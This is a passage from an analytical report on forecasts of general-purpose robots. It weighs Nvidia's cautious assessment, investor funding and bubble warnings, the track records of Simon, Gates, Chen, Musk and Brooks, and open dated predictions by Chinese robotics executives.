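On 9 November 2026 Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, gave reporters in Seoul a more cautious account than Huang's. He said self-driving cars and autonomous mobile robots, which carry goods around factories and warehouses, were in early commercial use. He compared this stage to a sprinter meeting the Olympic qualifying time before competing for gold. He thought arms that pick up and move objects could also be used commercially. But he said robots' "brains" were not yet good enough for very precise work with five fingers, which needed considerable further research, according to Kwon Seo-ah (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

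Talla also listed what robots would need before companies could sell them by the million: accuracy across many tasks, reliability when they repeat a task, safety, an acceptable cost, and people who are comfortable around them. The Mercedes trial addressed accuracy and reliability for a single task.

His assessment is credible because Nvidia would gain from a more optimistic one. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, has also called true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Talla's figures for mobile robots are less credible. He said factories and warehouses had adopted about ten times as many in the past year as in the year before, but the IFR's count of transport and logistics robots rose by 21 per cent in 2025, to 117,500. Either most of the jump came in 2026 or Talla was counting a narrower group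 of robots.

### What the money shows

Investors have paid for capabilities far beyond those of today's robots. The table lists the main private funding rounds, with valuations as of the dates shown.

| Company | Product | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Humanoids | Over $1 billion (September 2025) | $39 billion |
| Skild AI | Robot models | $1.4 billion (January 2026) | Over $14 billion |
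| Physical Intelligence | Robot models | $600 million (November 2025) | $5.6 billion |
| Apptronik | Humanoids | $520 million (February 2026) | About $5 billion |
| Spirit AI | Robot models and humanoids | Over $670 million (2024 to September 2026) | About $3 billion |

Unitree expected to raise another 6.1 billion yuan, or about $900 million, by listing its shares in Shanghai in 2026. These six companies alone account for about $5 billion, almost all of it from 2025 and 2026.

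The money counts as evidence partly because some investors know the robots well. Mercedes-Benz and Google have invested in Apptronik, and JD.com has invested in Spirit AI. A company that has a robot on its own production line can see how often it fails, while outsiders don't have that information.

Investment can also help the prediction come true by funding the collection of training data, which narrows Goldberg's data gap. Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin where its robots collect training data, according to *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026). Spirit AI employs about 1,000 contractors who wear recording equipment at home or in factories. If each recorded 20 hours a week, they would collect about a million hours in a year, twice as much as Generalist used to train GEN-1.

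Skild's valuation is roughly 230 times its annual revenue at the 2025 rate, but a high valuation doesn't mean that investors expect success. If a company has a one in twenty chance of becoming worth $300 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, an investor who can afford the loss could reasonably value it at $15 billion while thinking that it will probably fail. Carmakers' investments have also failed before. Ford and Volkswagen backed the self-driving company Argo AI at a valuation of more than $7 billion in 2020, and it closed two years later.

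Links between investors and customers weaken the evidence further. Skild can spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips. In the Mercedes trial, the customer and the supplier of the AI model both owned shares in the robot's maker. Both were well informed but had a reason to present the results favourably.

Nvidia's sales are firmer evidence, because customers have paid for the products. But its physical AI revenue of nearly $10 billion a year includes self-driving. According to Bu, Huang described self-driving in July 2026 as so far the only use of robots with a large enough market, fairly standard technology and real economic value. The revenue figure therefore shows little about demand for general-purpose robots. Some of the revenue may also come from startups that are spending investors' money and don't yet have many customers.

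Chinese officials have warned of a bubble. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and should stop very similar products from flooding the market and crowding out research. AgiBot and Unitree have about three-quarters of world shipments, according to ChinaTechNews. By Counterpoint's count, that left about 5,500 robots for all other makers in the first half of 2026, or fewer than 40 on average for each of the other Chinese companies. Many of these companies could fail even if the technology works. A general loss of investor confidence would do more damage, because investors are paying for much of the training data and for the trials in which engineers find rare failures.

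## How earlier predictions about robots turned out

For at least sixty years, people have been predicting robots that can do any job. Readers can score such a prediction only if it includes an event, a date and a test that would convince someone who expected the opposite. Huang's January 2025 statement has an event but no clear date or test, so nobody can show that it was wrong. Several of the best-known predictions about robots have the same defect.

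Sceptics' predictions are also easier to get right than optimists'. Sceptics usually predict that something will not happen before a certain year, while optimists usually predict that it will. Many technologies arrive late or never, so a sceptic can build up a good record without knowing much about any of them.

### Herbert Simon and Bill Gates

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That gives a deadline of 1985. *This week in The History of AI* credits the sentence to *The New Science of Management Decision*, which Simon first published in 1960, so the deadline may have been 1980.

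He was wrong in either case. By 1985 factories had robots that welded and painted by repeating programmed movements, but no machine could do the work of a cleaner or an electrician. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* blames the method of the time, symbolic AI, in which programs reasoned with handwritten rules.

The next famous forecast, *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007), is harder to score. Gates compared robotics to the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s, when he co-founded Microsoft, but wrote that no one could say when, "or even if", the robotics industry would reach critical mass. The dates in the article came from others. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. The Japanese Robot Association expected personal robots to be a $50 billion industry by 2025, ten times its size when Gates was writing. Whether that forecast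 was right depends on whether toys, drones and lawnmowers count as personal robots.

Gates was right about what home robots would look like. He expected a few to resemble people and most to be devices for one household task, and cleaning robots have been by far the most successful. He was less accurate about what held robotics back. He thought the industry lacked common software, as the personal computer industry had before Microsoft's version of the BASIC programming language, and Microsoft built a set of robot programming tools to provide it. Roboticists did get common software, mainly the free Robot Operating System, but general-purpose robots did not follow. Gates had also listed grasping objects "of varying sizes, textures and fragility" among the unsolved problems, and it still holds robots back.

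### Peter Chen and Covariant

Peter Chen made the comparison with ChatGPT more than a year before Huang's CES speech. He ran Covariant, a Californian company whose software let robot arms pick goods in warehouses. In November 2023 he published an article arguing that robotics' "GPT moment" was near. In an interview with Jones (2023), *Has AI Robotics Revolution Met Its ChatGPT Moment?*, he first compared robotics to language AI before ChatGPT, but later said that the moment was "happening now". He expected a slower take-off than in language, because somebody has to install each robot.

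His evidence was that a single model already handled cosmetics, clothing, groceries and medicines for different customers. In early 2024, Chen added in *Foundation models and the future of robotics* that hundreds of connected robots on four continents were sharing what they learned. The robots all did warehouse work, so this was evidence that a model could handle many objects, but not that it could do many kinds of task.

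In August 2024 Amazon hired Chen, two of his co-founders and about a quarter of Covariant's staff, and bought a non-exclusive licence to its models. Covariant kept serving its dozens of customers under a new chief executive. It then had hundreds of robots in use, while Amazon had more than 750,000, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*. Pieter Abbeel, one of the founders, has since taken charge of Amazon's research on frontier AI models, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025).

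Chen gave no date or test for his prediction, so it cannot be scored as right or wrong, and what happened to his company, Covariant, is evidence both for and against it. Covariant was developing robot foundation models, which became the field's main approach, and one of the world's largest users of robots paid for its models. But Chen left within a year, which founders who expect explosive growth do not usually do, and Covariant had not grown explosively.

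### Elon Musk's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given far more dates than Chen. He announced the company's humanoid, later named Optimus, in August 2021 and said there would probably be a prototype in 2022. A prototype walked across a stage in September 2022.

Elon Musk's predictions about when Tesla would produce its Optimus robot and put it to useful work did not come true. In April 2022 he hoped to start production in 2023. On an earnings call in April 2024 he expected Optimus to be doing useful tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of that year, and thought Tesla might sell it to other companies by the end of 2025. Two months later he told shareholders that more than a thousand would be working at Tesla in 2025. In January 2025 he said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 that year. He thought several thousand was more likely, and was confident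 they would be doing useful things by December.

In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development. It had done some basic tasks in Tesla's factories, but the company was not using it there "in a material way". The same month he said that Tesla would sell humanoids to the public by the end of 2027.

Musk correctly predicted a demonstration but was repeatedly wrong about when the robot would be useful. His 2025 targets for driverless taxis were also too optimistic. Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that in October Musk promised to expand Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November the target was to double the fleet to about 60.

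### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a skeptic, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has reviewed them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. Most are predictions that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which are easier to get right than predictions that it will happen by then. They were still bold at the time, because many executives were promising earlier dates. Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

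Brooks correctly predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. In January 2026 he knew of no robot that could cope with a cluttered home and even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful in a home. Physical Intelligence had tested its robots in unfamiliar homes by then, but they were on wheels, so they do not meet his test. In his July 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still reported no such demonstration.

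Brooks also predicted that a robot able to carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2025 and in use no earlier than 2028. In July he declared the 2028 prediction correct 18 months early, because nobody had shown a plausible demonstration. He says his predictions have been a little too optimistic, since progress on many of these problems has been slower than he expected.

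At least one of his predictions failed by his own account. He had expected products by 2025 that could hold a conversation with long-term context and without falling into recognisable patterns. Chatbots did avoid recognisable patterns, but in January 2026 he judged that they still lacked the lasting memory needed for long-term context. Many people whose chatbots remember earlier conversations would judge the prediction less harshly.

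Driverless taxis are the most disputed case. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded in January 2025 that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not count his prediction as a failure, because people remotely help the cars when they get stuck and Waymo often chooses the pick-up and drop-off points.

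A taxi service that relies on remote helpers costs more to expand and can fail all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and, at some of them, sent requests for remote helpers to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked junctions. Still, most passengers would say they had ridden in a driverless taxi.

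In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his rule and allowed taxis with remote helpers to count towards a different prediction, that driverless services would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. The change did not hurt that prediction, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026. If he applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 prediction, only the pick-up points would remain in dispute. Humanoids that need teleoperation will cause the same dispute, so forecasters should say in advance how much human help they allow.

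Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027 and would come from research already published. Large language models fit both conditions, since they took off in 2023 and the key paper dates from June 2017. But he admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" and was lucky with the year. At the beginning of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he still thought the next big thing might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Most of his predictions are about how slowly products spread, which he is good at judging. He has a much thinner record of predicting which methods will work, and his claim that today's training methods will not produce dexterity is a prediction of that kind.

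### Forecasts still open

Several heads of Chinese robotics companies made dated forecasts in 2026. The table sets them beside those of Musk and Brooks.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | Robots do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | Within one or two years |
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | September 2026 | A "GPT-3.0 milestone": robots make a reasonable attempt at a spoken request | Mid-2027 |
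| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | August 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" for robots | End of 2027 |
| Wang He, Galbot | July 2026 | "ChatGPT moment", with models that could reach 70–80% success on untrained tasks | End of 2028 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2026 | Sale of humanoids to the public | End of 2027 |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030 |

Wang Xingxing has proposed the clearest test for a ChatGPT moment defined by what robots can do. A robot must succeed at 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of settings. One that barely passed could succeed at as few as 64 per cent of all tasks (0.8 × 0.8) if it failed completely in the remaining settings. The test does not specify who chooses the tasks or whether a person may help.

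Wang Xingxing's forecast has changed considerably. In August 2025 he said the moment was five years away at most, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In July 2026 he said it was two to three years away at the earliest, according to Yicai's *宇树科技王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快在两三年内到来* (2026). In August he repeated that estimate and added that it could take as many as ten years. Two months later he shortened the forecast to one or two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

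Wang made the last change because Unitree had tried OpenAI's GPT-6 on several kinds of robot after its release, and he found the results very good. He thought that GPT-7, due in 2027, might solve the remaining problems, and said his biggest mistake had been "not believing in AI enough". He has not always said what would please investors, and gave his most cautious forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460 per cent on their stock market debut. But his forecast moved by years within two months, so it is a weak guide to when the event will happen.

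Gao's milestone, as AsiaOne quotes him, requires only that a robot take reasonable actions "to attempt the task". That is easier than completing most general-purpose tasks, which is how AsiaOne introduces the milestone. Some of the robots in the 2026 laboratory tests arguably do what Gao describes already. Gao compares the milestone to GPT-3, which came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, so by his analogy the ChatGPT moment would come around the end of 2029. He expects robots to do simple work in shops and other services from about 2028 and says that homes are far harder.

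Gulf Times' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) quotes Wang Xiaogang on several checkable targets, though he gave no test for the breakthrough itself. ACE plans to have robots in at least 1,000 shops within a year and 10,000 within two, and expects to collect tens of millions of hours of data by about August 2028. Wang says that data will help bring about the breakthrough, but much of it would arrive after his 2027 deadline. Even if the breakthrough comes on time, he expects broad commercial use to take another four to five years.

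Wang He bases his predicted date on how fast data is accumulating and models are improving, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). The success rate in his prediction is close to the one Skild AI has reported for single steps of new tasks. Galbot could reach that rate soon if he means single steps, or much later if he means whole tasks.

A newer forecast by Brooks breaks the scoring rule. He says that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but may improve markedly before then. He gives no measure of "pathetic", so he and his critics could look at the same robot in 2036 and both claim to have been right.

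His criticism of a humanoid maker's chief executive, who predicted robots in 10 per cent of US households by 2030, is better supported. That would take about 13 million robots. Starting from roughly 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, makers would have to nearly quadruple their output every year to 2030 and send every robot to an American home. Output grew faster than that in the past year, but from a very small base and mostly for buyers other than households.

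Researchers who don't sell robots have predicted much later dates for a more demanding event. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, which is close to what Simon had predicted for 1985. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are almost the same, so the 69-year difference shows how strongly the wording affects such forecasts. The survey also predates nearly all the robot models of the past three years.

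### How much past failures prove

An event can still happen after every earlier prediction of its date has failed. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

An estimate based only on the record depends heavily on the starting year. Suppose the breakthrough is equally likely every year and nothing is known beforehand about how likely that is. After n years without it, the probability that it will happen within the next k years is k/(n + k + 1), a version of Laplace's rule of succession. Counting from Simon's book in 1965, n is 61, and the chance within five years is 5/67, or about 7 per cent. Counting from the first vision-language-action models in 2023, n is 3, and the chance is 5/9, or 56 per cent.

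Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the chance is not the same every year. The gap between them comes entirely from the choice of which years to count. Someone who thinks learning from data has changed robotics can ignore most of the failures, since Simon relied on hand-written rules and Gates on better programming tools, but anyone who thinks the obstacles are the same as before has to count them all.

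Language models have recently done robot tasks that nobody programmed, which no earlier method allowed. But a better model does not fix short battery life or weak hands. Brooks, who began building humanoids in 1992, says that a slide from his 1998 talks contains much the same sales pitch that companies use today. The problems he lists include batteries that last minutes, robots that cannot get up after a fall, and emergency stops that cut the power and may make a walking robot topple onto somebody. A company can fix each of these, but only by redesigning and testing hardware, which takes longer than updating software.

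People also forget the machines that became ordinary when they recall the robot butler that never came. A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Brooks was surprised by how quickly hardware as complicated as SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket could spread. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Each of these machines does one job, however, so their success is better evidence of how fast a working product can spread than of whether a general-purpose robot will work.

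Forecasters often have something to sell. Musk's dates support Tesla's share price, and ACE Robotics plans to go public as early as the rules permit. Predicting an early date attracts money and staff, and companies have so far suffered little for missing one. This is a good reason to add years to a seller's forecast, but not all sellers are optimists. At an industry event in late 2025, several founders of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations, and one compared today's robots to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and would lose business if humanoids could do the same work.
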